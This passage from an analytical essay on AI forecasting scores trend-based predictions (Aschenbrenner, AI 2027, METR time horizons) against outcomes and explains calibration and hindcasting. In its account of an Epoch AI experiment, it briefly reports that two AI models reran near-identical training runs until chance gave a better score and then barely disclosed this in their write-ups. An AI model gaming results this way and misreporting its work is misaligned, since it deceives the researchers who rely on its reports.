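Karnofsky made a different objection in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), written for the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argued that we should adjust a rough estimate towards a prior, meaning what we would have expected before seeing it, even if the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. For example, a restaurant with three five-star reviews is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. If the prior and the estimate both have normally distributed errors, the best combined value is their average, with each weighted by one over the square of its error.

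Suppose the prior is 0 ± 1 and someone estimates 10. If the estimate's error is also 1, the combined estimate is 5, and if the error is 10, it is about 0.1. When the error is as large as the claim, a claim of X shrinks to X/(X² + 1), so above 1, a larger claim should move the estimate less. This doesn't apply to every trend line. On a logarithmic chart, the error in a point is often about half an order of magnitude whether the point is high or low, so a large value isn't necessarily less reliable.

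The same formula shows what each side gets right. Imagine that some capability is 5 OOMs away. Comparable trends have grown by 0.5 ± 0.25 OOMs a year, and a rough calculation for this one gives 1.5 ± 0.5. The weights are 1/0.25² = 16 and 1/0.5² = 4, so the combined rate is

(16 × 0.5 + 4 × 1.5) / 20 = 0.7 OOMs a year.

| How the forecaster treats the rough estimate | Rate (OOMs a year) | Years to cover 5 OOMs |
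|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.5 | 10 |
| Takes it literally | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Combines it with the prior | 0.7 | 7.1 |

Ignoring the estimate because it is rough, which Alexander would warn against, would make the forecast almost three years too long. Taking it literally, which Karnofsky would warn against, would make the forecast almost four years too short. A second, independent rough estimate of 1.5 would raise the combined rate to 0.83 and cut the time to six years.

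Karnofsky's method is weakest in its prior, which is usually a made-up number too. If the forecaster trusted the comparable trends less and set the prior at 0.5 ± 0.5, the combined rate would be 1.0 and the time five years instead of seven. GiveWell acknowledges this difficulty using the example of BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews with an average score. The site gives no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticises the idea that such adjustments easily fix rough estimates.

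The hardest part of AI forecasting is deciding which cases are comparable. Humbali, a character in Yudkowsky's essay, keeps insisting that uncertain people should move their forecasts towards Moravec's forecast of 2010, since it is the only base rate available. Yudkowsky answers that a base rate has to come from sufficiently similar cases, and that evolution producing a brain is not similar enough to engineers building an AI.

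Cotra adjusted her estimate of algorithmic progress in the wrong direction. Her source gave 1.7x a year, and she lowered it to about 1.3x on general grounds, but Epoch AI later estimated 3.0x. Measured in orders of magnitude, just under a third of her error came from the adjustment and the rest from the source. Because she stated both numbers and her reasons for the change, readers could undo the adjustment, and some did.

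## Comparing past trend forecasts with what happened

When a forecaster names a quantity, a level and a date, anyone can score the forecast once the date has passed. Several people have scored Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027* this way, but their scores are hard to interpret because few of them compared the forecast with a simpler one.

### Scoring the quantity, the date and the outcome

A trend forecast can be right about the plotted quantity but wrong about the date or the outcome. Moravec, for example, was right about computing power but wrong about human-level AI. A single verdict such as "on track" hides these differences, so a grader should score the quantity, the date and the outcome separately.

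A forecast's score also needs to be compared with the scores of other forecasts. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about one hour. At the time, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months over the long run and every 3.5 months since 2024. About a year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. The table shows what three simple forecasts starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have given.

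| Forecast | Horizon in February 2026 | Error in OOMs | Reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 1.08 too low | never |
| Long-run rate continues (7 months) | 3.3 hours | 0.56 too low | March 2027 |
| Recent rate continues (3.5 months) | 10.8 hours | 0.05 too low | March 2026 |

METR's long-run trend line correctly forecast continued growth in time horizons, but it was 13 months late. Assuming that the previous year's rate would continue gave an almost exact forecast. Barry's correction for noise in the human completion times would cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The forecast from the recent rate would then be 0.15 orders of magnitude too high and the one from the long-run rate 0.37 too low, so the recent rate would still be closer. One comparison can't show that the recent rate is usually the better guide, and neither forecast's accuracy shows whether longer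 horizons made AI more useful.

Before looking at the results, the grader should also decide which systems count, whose estimates to use, how far off a forecast can be and still count as correct, and what to do with ambiguous claims. The grades for Aschenbrenner's essay depend heavily on these choices.

### Aschenbrenner's drivers after one year

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle compared the essay with public data. For training compute, he started from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023 and added half an order of magnitude a year, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2025. He made similar comparisons for the other drivers and for the spending, chips and electricity behind them.

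| Item | Aschenbrenner's line, as Delisle read it | Delisle's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.5 OOMs a year | Grok 3 is 0.3 to 0.4 OOMs above the line; Claude Opus 4 is 0.24 below; GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 are 0.2 to 0.5 below |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.5 OOMs a year | About 0.55 a year, plausibly 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Unhobbling | 0.5 OOMs a year | About 0.56 a year, plausibly 0.2 to 0.9 |
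| Largest training cluster | 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| Yearly AI investment | $300 billion | About $320 billion at four companies, not all of it for AI |
| AI chips made in 2025 | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| AI's share of advanced production at the chipmaker TSMC | Mid-teens, in per cent | 6% to 7% |
| AI's share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3% to 2.9% |
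| AI revenue, early 2025 | $10 billion a year | $13 billion a year at Microsoft |

Delisle concluded that the evidence "roughly supported" the predicted pace. He warned that many of the compute figures are speculative, that nobody knows how far the algorithmic gains overlap, and that converting better abilities into orders of magnitude is "heuristic and unrigorous". He didn't try to judge whether growth in infrastructure would produce the expected abilities.

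Some of Delisle's verdicts are more favorable than his numbers support. His verdict on compute depends on whose models count as the frontier. If the largest known training run counts, the forecast was slightly too low, because Grok 3 exceeded it. But Delisle named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the frontier companies, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models he could estimate were below the trend line by a factor of two or three. He had no usable estimate for OpenAI's reasoning models or for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

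Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, was 0.76 orders of magnitude below the trend line by the standard count of computation. Delisle argued that this count leaves out some of the computation, and that including it could almost close the gap. But that comparison is fair only if GPT-4's figure includes the same additional computation.

His figure for algorithms uses the wrong time span. He multiplied cautious gains of 1.5x from better training procedures, 2x from a more efficient model design and 1.2x from better data to get about 3.5x, and took 10x as the optimistic total. He then spread these gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but GPT-4 was 27 months old in June 2025. Over 27 months, the same gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's trend instead of on it. The inputs are also doubtful, since one reader pointed out that labs adopt few of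 the training procedures whose inventors claim large savings.

For chips, Delisle counted all his 2025 checkpoints as met, although AI's share of TSMC's advanced production was less than half of the forecast. The electricity figure includes power stations that companies had contracted for 2025 to 2027 but weren't yet using. He scored unhobbling against half an order of magnitude a year, but Aschenbrenner gives no rate in the main text of his chapter, only that the gains are of "a roughly similar magnitude" to those from compute and algorithms.

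### The essay after two years

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions using evidence from mid-2026. It rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The author used Claude for much of the research and drafting, and updates the grades on a website. The "on track" grade for effective compute cites Delisle, so the two evaluations are not independent on that point.

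The grade for revenue depends heavily on definitions. Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The scorecard counts this as a miss, citing Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation, which put the most generous figure at about $60 billion. At Aschenbrenner's rate of one doubling every six months, $60 billion in March becomes $85 billion by the end of June, which would put revenue about six weeks behind his forecast. If the forecast refers to a single AI company such as OpenAI, the reported figure that spring was about $25 billion, which is nine months behind his line.

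Aschenbrenner's clear failure was expecting freely available models to fall far behind the leading ones. The scorecard puts models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen three to six months behind. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) finds a similar split on a larger scale. By May 2026, most of his forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or had evidence behind them, while most of the political ones had not. The US government hadn't merged the leading AI labs and had loosened its controls on chip exports, which he expected it to tighten.

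In the post, he concludes that his method works for regular processes, such as computing and energy, but works badly for politics. Although that is plausible, he didn't make the political forecasts by extending a line, so their failure counts against him as a forecaster but doesn't test the method. He also found this rule after seeing which forecasts had failed. It would be more convincing if someone used it successfully to predict which new forecasts would fail.

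Aschenbrenner's most successful forecast of an outcome was for GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% and PhDs in the relevant field about 80%, and he expected models to beat the benchmark within "the next generation or two". According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, GPT-5 scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3%. He never defined a generation, but the forecast was right on any reasonable definition.

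### Can models do an AI researcher's work by 2027?

Nothing that happens in 2027 can refute Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by then is "strikingly plausible", because plausible things often don't happen. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, he makes the stronger claim that "we are on course for AGI by 2027", by which he means a system that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer".

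The stronger version can be proved wrong, because his projection runs only through the end of 2027 and "fully" sets a high bar. But he names no test or judge, and the words "or engineer" would let his defenders count a system that writes excellent code but has no good research ideas. Sceptics can be just as vague. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of that year, and people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

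The laboratories' own measures show rapid gains on short tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI concludes that people are "still central to AI development".

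If the odds of success in these figures keep multiplying at the same rate until the end of 2027, the success rate would reach about 87% for both lengths of task. But this projection is based on two points, and it covers tasks of up to one working day, while research projects last for months.

The data points are uncertain too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give agents as the models improved. The figures exaggerate the gain if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they started handing over harder ones. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models, although one said an agent had suggested important ones.

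The same report gives a rough check on whether all this help has sped up AI progress. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference of about 17% could mean a small acceleration or none, because the figures come from different versions of the index and cover different, overlapping periods. Even a small acceleration would be far from the decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less that Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could achieve.

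Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested research ability directly for Epoch AI. They gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved none.

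Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and mentioned this only briefly or not at all in their write-ups. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still failed to match it. Owen and Bye judge that AI is "far from automating AI R&D" but add that progress has been exceptionally fast. Their early results cover only one paper, so the 15% has a wide margin of error as a measure of general research ability.

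Outsiders can't easily check what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

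The strong claim had not come true by November 2026, but it has a little over a year left, so the right grade is "open." A test like Owen and Bye's could make the claim easy to score. Someone could collect twenty research papers from late 2027 that no model has seen, give a system the same problems and computing budgets, and count the claim as true if, without help, it matches the human results on at least half. People would disagree about both numbers, but they could settle them before seeing any results.

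### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Their overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the category averages because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which would otherwise dominate the score. Choosing the less flattering result counts in their favour.

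The individual results vary a great deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 points, while theirs missed by 10.5.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's date.
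- METR's 80% time horizons moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. Compared with the curve that the authors had published by mistake, the pace was 0.66.
- Their estimate of how much AI speeds up research at AI companies was well behind. The main reason is that they lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, after METR found that AI tools had slowed down a group of experienced programmers.

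The last of these is only partly a comparison with reality. The speed-up was not measured directly for either date, so the comparison is between a new guess and an old one. The time-horizon result shows that a forecast's grade also depends on which version of the forecast the grader uses.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Some of the increase may come from grading a different list of predictions rather than from faster progress. The group had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It had also split the research speed-up into separate figures for public and internal models. The group said that its largest error was about the public's interest in AI, and that China's government hadn't merged the country's AI projects as the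 scenario described.

The authors also use the pace to adjust the forecast date, calculating that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed and in early 2028 at 60%. This relies on another linking assumption, that revenue, compute, test scores and the milestone all run late by the same proportion. The adjustment also stretches the scenario without changing its shape, so a curve that accelerates in the original still accelerates.

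A pace of 65% or 75% is hard to judge without a baseline. The grading included no simple baseline forecast for the same 15 predictions, so it shows how far reality fell behind the scenario, but not whether the scenario did better than assuming that 2024's growth rates would continue.

### Forecasters who relied on judgement

Supporters of trend lines often compare them with expert forecasts that underestimated AI. Aschenbrenner's main example is MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. That August, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022, and the median machine-learning researcher was even more pessimistic. The actual score was about 50%, far above the top of the forecasters' range. By 2024 the best score was over 90%.

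The forecasters were badly wrong, but the case doesn't show that a trend line would have done better. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced MATH, based its own pessimistic prediction on a trend. It states that bigger budgets and models would be "impractical" for strong mathematical reasoning "if scaling trends continue". The winning model, Minerva, used voting among many answers, which is unhobbling in Aschenbrenner's terms and so isn't part of his line. People who extrapolated the trend in model size would have missed the jump too.

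Later forecasts have missed in both directions. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the result was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*. The forecast for the benchmark in *AI 2027* was also too high, so the trend-based scenario had no advantage there.

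The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Meanwhile, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved its dates for AGI later. In February 2026, according to the two-year scorecard, about 2,000 forecasters put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In July the site's forecast for its "first general AI system" was October 2032.

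These two findings can both be right, because benchmark scores can rise faster than experts expect while forecasters move to a later date for AGI, if they decide that high scores mean less than they had thought. The later date on Metaculus is also a change of opinion, which can't be proved wrong until the date passes or AGI arrives. A fair comparison uses questions that have already closed, and the evidence from those is thin. It shows that experts often underestimate how fast test scores will rise, which is a reason to take a rising trend line seriously. It is much weaker evidence on whether a trend line can predict when AI will be able to work as a researcher, because none of the closed questions was about that.

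### Why one success is weak support for the method

Delisle's favourable results for investment, chips and electricity are largely one result, because companies that spend more on data centres also buy more chips and sign more electricity contracts. Suppose each success is three times as likely under a good forecasting method as under a poor one. Three independent successes would give a likelihood ratio of 27, but if the chip and electricity results simply follow from the spending, the ratio stays near 3. The same applies across forecasters. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both assumed that investment in AI would keep growing quickly, so a collapse in 2025 would have hurt both forecasts.

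Forecasters also tend to get attention after they have been right. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote the scenario "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander says that a reader who didn't notice the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after he wrote it, and his record later helped draw attention to *AI 2027*.

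The failures get less attention, but *2025 in AI predictions* lists some of them. Elon Musk had said that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within a year, which the list grades as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which it did not. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, during 2025, but none did.

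A successful forecast is weaker evidence for its method if people hear about it only because it succeeded. Suppose a good method gives a successful forecast half the time and a poor one succeeds 10% of the time by luck. If someone picks a forecaster in advance and the forecast succeeds, the likelihood ratio in favour of the good method is 5. But suppose 50 people publish independent forecasts and the public hears only about the most successful. If all 50 use the poor method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. If they all use the good method, the chance is almost 100%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

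Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is stronger evidence than a single correct date, because it made many claims, and a whole sequence of events is harder to match by luck. The predictions he published after he became known are better evidence still. He and his colleagues made them in public, with numbers, and then graded them, including the ones they got wrong. By their own figures, the second forecast predicted faster progress than occurred.

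A line can also be right because errors in its parts cancel, though Cotra's errors didn't, and her total was wrong. By Delisle's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic were a third to a half of an order of magnitude (OOM) behind the compute trend by spring 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4. That means their training compute had grown by about 0.3 OOMs a year instead of 0.5. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by about 6x, or 0.8 OOMs, a year, instead of Aschenbrenner's 0.5. The two add up to 1.1 OOMs a year, close to his total of 1. The estimate for algorithms has a wide range, so the match may be partly luck, but it shows that a correct total doesn't confirm the parts.

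The relative contributions of compute and algorithms matter for the next forecast. If they contribute equally, as Aschenbrenner assumed, halting compute growth would halve the yearly increase in effective compute. If compute contributes only 0.3 of 1.1 OOMs, the same halt would reduce the increase by just over a quarter, unless algorithmic progress itself depends on having more compute for experiments.

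## What it would take to calibrate a trend forecast

A single correct forecast is weak support for a method, but a long record of forecasts with stated probabilities can be strong support. Researchers have built such records for the prices of solar panels, transistors and dozens of chemicals. AI forecasters have barely started building them, partly because their data make it hard.

### Calibration, coverage and scores

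Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For a quantity such as a price or a time horizon, a forecaster usually gives an interval instead of a single probability. Coverage is the share of results that fall inside their intervals, so 80% intervals should cover about 80% of the results.

Many forecast intervals contain the true value less often than they should. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of how well language models forecast quantities, the best model's 90% intervals contained the true value 79.1% of the time and the worst model's 61.5%. Coverage can also fall as a forecast reaches further ahead. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares several models of birth rates. For populations with moderately low fertility, the 80% intervals of one model, BayesTFR,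 covered only about 63% of results in the last five years of the forecasts.

A forecaster can reach 80% coverage without forecasting well by making four intervals out of five absurdly wide and the fifth absurdly narrow. The Winkler score, where lower is better, discourages this by adding the width of the interval to a penalty for missing. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the result falls outside. An interval from 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) scores 1 if the result is inside and 2 if the result is 2.1 OOMs. An interval from 0 to 3 OOMs scores 3 in both cases.

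For events that either happen or don't, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose ten events are due and eight happen. The table shows the scores of three forecasters who each gave a single probability to all ten events.

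| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best Brier score and the best logarithmic score. The overconfident forecaster beats the 50% forecaster on the Brier score but loses on the logarithmic score, which penalizes near-certainty much more heavily when it is wrong. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70% and a worse score of 0.25 from saying 90%. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them. If one gave 80% to an event that happens and the other gave 40%, their scores differ by ln 2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour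 of the first.

Nguyen and Fithian used proper scores, including these two, to compare ways of estimating METR's time horizons. Their scores measure how well a model predicts which tasks an AI will solve. They don't measure how well a line predicts next year's AI, because the calculation doesn't use release dates. Calibration on past results has the same limit. The four curves in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* are almost equally well calibrated on METR's past results but disagree about the future. To learn which curve forecasts best, a forecaster has to score predictions for dates beyond the data.

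### Why a slope's interval is too narrow

Forecasters often report a confidence interval for a growth rate and use its two ends to draw a fan of future lines. That fan is too narrow because it covers uncertainty about the average growth rate but not future departures from that average. A prediction interval for a future value has to cover both.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, separate the two sources of error. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

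y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years from the latest value. If μ̂ is the estimate, the forecast error is

τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of the τ shocks still to come).

The variance of the slope's part is K²τ²/m, and the variance of the shocks is K²τ, so the total is

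K²(τ + τ²/m).

The table gives the typical errors for a forecast based on six yearly changes, in units of K.

| Years ahead | From the slope alone | From future shocks alone | Both | Both, with K estimated from the same six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 6.7 |

The last column is larger because a forecaster with six changes must also estimate K and will sometimes underestimate it. Farmer and Lafond show that estimating K multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 5/3 here. If the estimated K is 0.3 OOMs, or a factor of two, the typical error five years ahead is about 1.2 OOMs, or a factor of 15.

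Suppose a forecaster with six changes computes an 80% confidence interval for the slope and presents the fan as an 80% forecast. If the random-walk model is right, the fan will contain the true value only about 40% of the time one year ahead and 63% of the time five years ahead. Coverage is worst at short range, where future shocks cause most of the error. More data would reduce the error from estimating the slope but not the error from shocks.

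The random walk treats a surprise as lasting, so its forecast starts from the latest point, whereas a least-squares line treats each point's distance from the line as temporary and forecasts from the line. Its estimated drift is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between don't affect it. The random walk suits accurately recorded quantities better than rough estimates, because an error in the newest point shifts the whole forecast and also changes its slope. With seven yearly estimates that are each off by half an OOM, the drift has an error of 0.12 OOMs a year, compared with 0.09 for a least-squares slope.

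### Hindcasting step by step

The formula is valid only if the model is, so researchers check it with hindcasts. They make forecasts using only the data available at an earlier date, then compare them with what followed. Four invented values, 1, 5, 8 and 40, are enough to show the procedure. Their base-ten logarithms are 0, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.60.

1. Cut the series after the second year. The hindcaster knows only 0 and 0.70, so the estimated growth is 0.70 OOMs a year.
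2. Predict the hidden years. The forecasts are 1.40 for the third year and 2.10 for the fourth.
3. Record the errors. Both forecasts are 0.50 OOMs too high.
4. Move the cut forward a year and repeat. Growth now averages 0.45 OOMs a year, and the forecast for the fourth year is 1.35, which is 0.25 too low.
5. Group the errors by how far ahead each forecast looked, and compare them with the intervals that the method would have given.

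The exercise yields three errors from four points, but two of the errors come from the same early overestimate of growth, so they are nearly one piece of evidence. Long series have the same problem, because neighbouring cuts share most of their data.

Hindsight can also bias a hindcast. If a forecaster chose an exponential because the whole record looks exponential, hiding the last few years doesn't remove their influence on that choice. A strict hindcast also uses the figures as they stood at the time. METR has since revised its time horizons for older models, so a hindcast from today's figures uses better data than a forecaster had in 2024.

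### What hindcasts found for other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. The formulas included the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production has also tended to grow exponentially.

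The formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on the hidden years. Nagy and colleagues treated this as overfitting and dropped it from the final comparison. Among the remaining formulas, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

They also forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels, using data up to 2009. Their estimate for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of two for 2020 to a factor of about five for 2030.

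Farmer and Lafond then asked whether anyone could predict the size of such errors in advance, as calibration requires. They collected 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Using only five yearly changes for each forecast, they made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. They divided every error by the estimated K for that technology so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as transistors, beer and titanium.

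Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced the difference to shocks that tend to continue, so one unusually good year often follows another. They added a parameter for this, θ, and a value of 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 horizons. With that value, a forecast five years ahead based on six changes has a typical error of about 5 units, up from 3.9.

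Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar modules shows how much difference the full error makes. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, with a K of 0.15 in natural logarithms. If that trend continued, they would cost about $0.15 per watt in 2030. With their parameters, uncertainty about the slope alone gives a 95% interval from $0.06 to $0.36, while the full prediction interval runs from about $0.02 to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. A forecaster who used only the slope's error would have put it below 1 in 10,000.

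Farmer and Lafond's evidence has some weaknesses. They decided which technologies were improving by looking at the complete series, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Nuclear electricity, which got more expensive, was one of the 13 they left out, so their errors may be smaller than a real forecaster's would have been. They chose θ = 0.63 to match the same errors they were explaining, while estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. The longest series, the cost of milk in the United States, supplies about a fifth of the hindcasts, although they report that giving each technology equal weight made no important difference. Beyond 11 years, progress was slower than forecast on average, so a method that is calibrated over a few years can still be biased over fifteen.

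### Are AI series long and stable enough?

Hindcasting needs long data series. If each forecast is fitted to five yearly changes, a series of T yearly values yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 hindcasts. The 34 years of data on solar modules yield 406. METR's record from 2019 to 2026, reduced to one value a year, yields 3. Forecasting from one model release to the next would yield more, but releases a few weeks apart mostly contain the same information.

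Farmer and Lafond made up for short series by pooling many technologies, assuming that all follow the same kind of process with different values of μ and K. Someone forecasting AI progress could pool training compute, benchmark scores, prices and time horizons, but these series are far less independent than the costs of transistors and polyester, since a few companies and the same wave of investment drive all of them.

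AI trends also speed up and slow down. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check, and that few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models to test this. METR first noticed faster growth in its own data in 2025, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, that observation was based on six data points. METR confirmed the faster growth in 2026 with a larger task suite. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

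Forecasting is still possible when trends have breaks of this kind. The cost series have them too, and Farmer and Lafond's errors include their effect. But breaks make it harder to choose how much history to use. For costs, errors kept shrinking as Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on more years, up to the 16 in their main results. This is expected if a technology's average rate stays the same. They report a similar pattern with up to 35 years, though only five of their series are long enough for that. For time horizons, the recent rate did better than the long-run one in the comparison after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that is only one case.

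Forecast errors may be larger for faster trends. Among the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, K, the size of a typical yearly shock, rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. DNA sequencing improved fastest, by 0.84 natural-log units a year, and had a K of 0.83. METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days equals growth of 1.29 units a year. If the same relation held at that speed, a typical yearly shock would be a factor of 2.7. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, so it is only a reason not to assume that AI progress will be as steady as the price of aluminium.

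The measurements are also incomplete, and they change between versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited a sample of AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the sample, including all those from 2026. He also compared seven systems that METR had tested on both versions of its task suite. A tenfold rise in time horizon on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 1.2 orders of magnitude on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio held throughout, a seven-month doubling time on the old tasks would become 5.8 months on the new ones without any change in the AIs. Costa concludes that a defensible dated forecast is "a claim about a versioned measurement system", so the forecaster has to state the version.

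Hindcasts also can't capture the effect of publishing a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recount Gordon Moore saying that his law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once chip companies planned around it. Nobody could have planned around a hindcast, so its error doesn't reflect any influence a famous trend line has on investment or on governments that want to slow AI down.

### How many forecasts would be enough?

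Suppose a forecaster publishes 80% intervals, and a critic suspects that they really cover only 60% of results. The number of independent forecasts needed to find out is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29.

Suppose a critic suspects that a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the result only 60% of the time. With 29 forecasts, the critic should reject the intervals if 19 or fewer contain the result. This rule has about a 5% chance of rejecting intervals that do have 80% coverage, and about an 80% chance of catching ones that have only 60%. Smaller faults take far more data to detect, and telling 80% coverage from 70% requires about 109 forecasts.

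Someone who forecast METR's leading time horizon six months ahead, and waited for each result before making the next forecast, would need 14 and a half years to collect 29. Making many forecasts at once is faster, but if AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, most of them will be too low together. When every pair of hits and misses has a correlation of ρ, n forecasts carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

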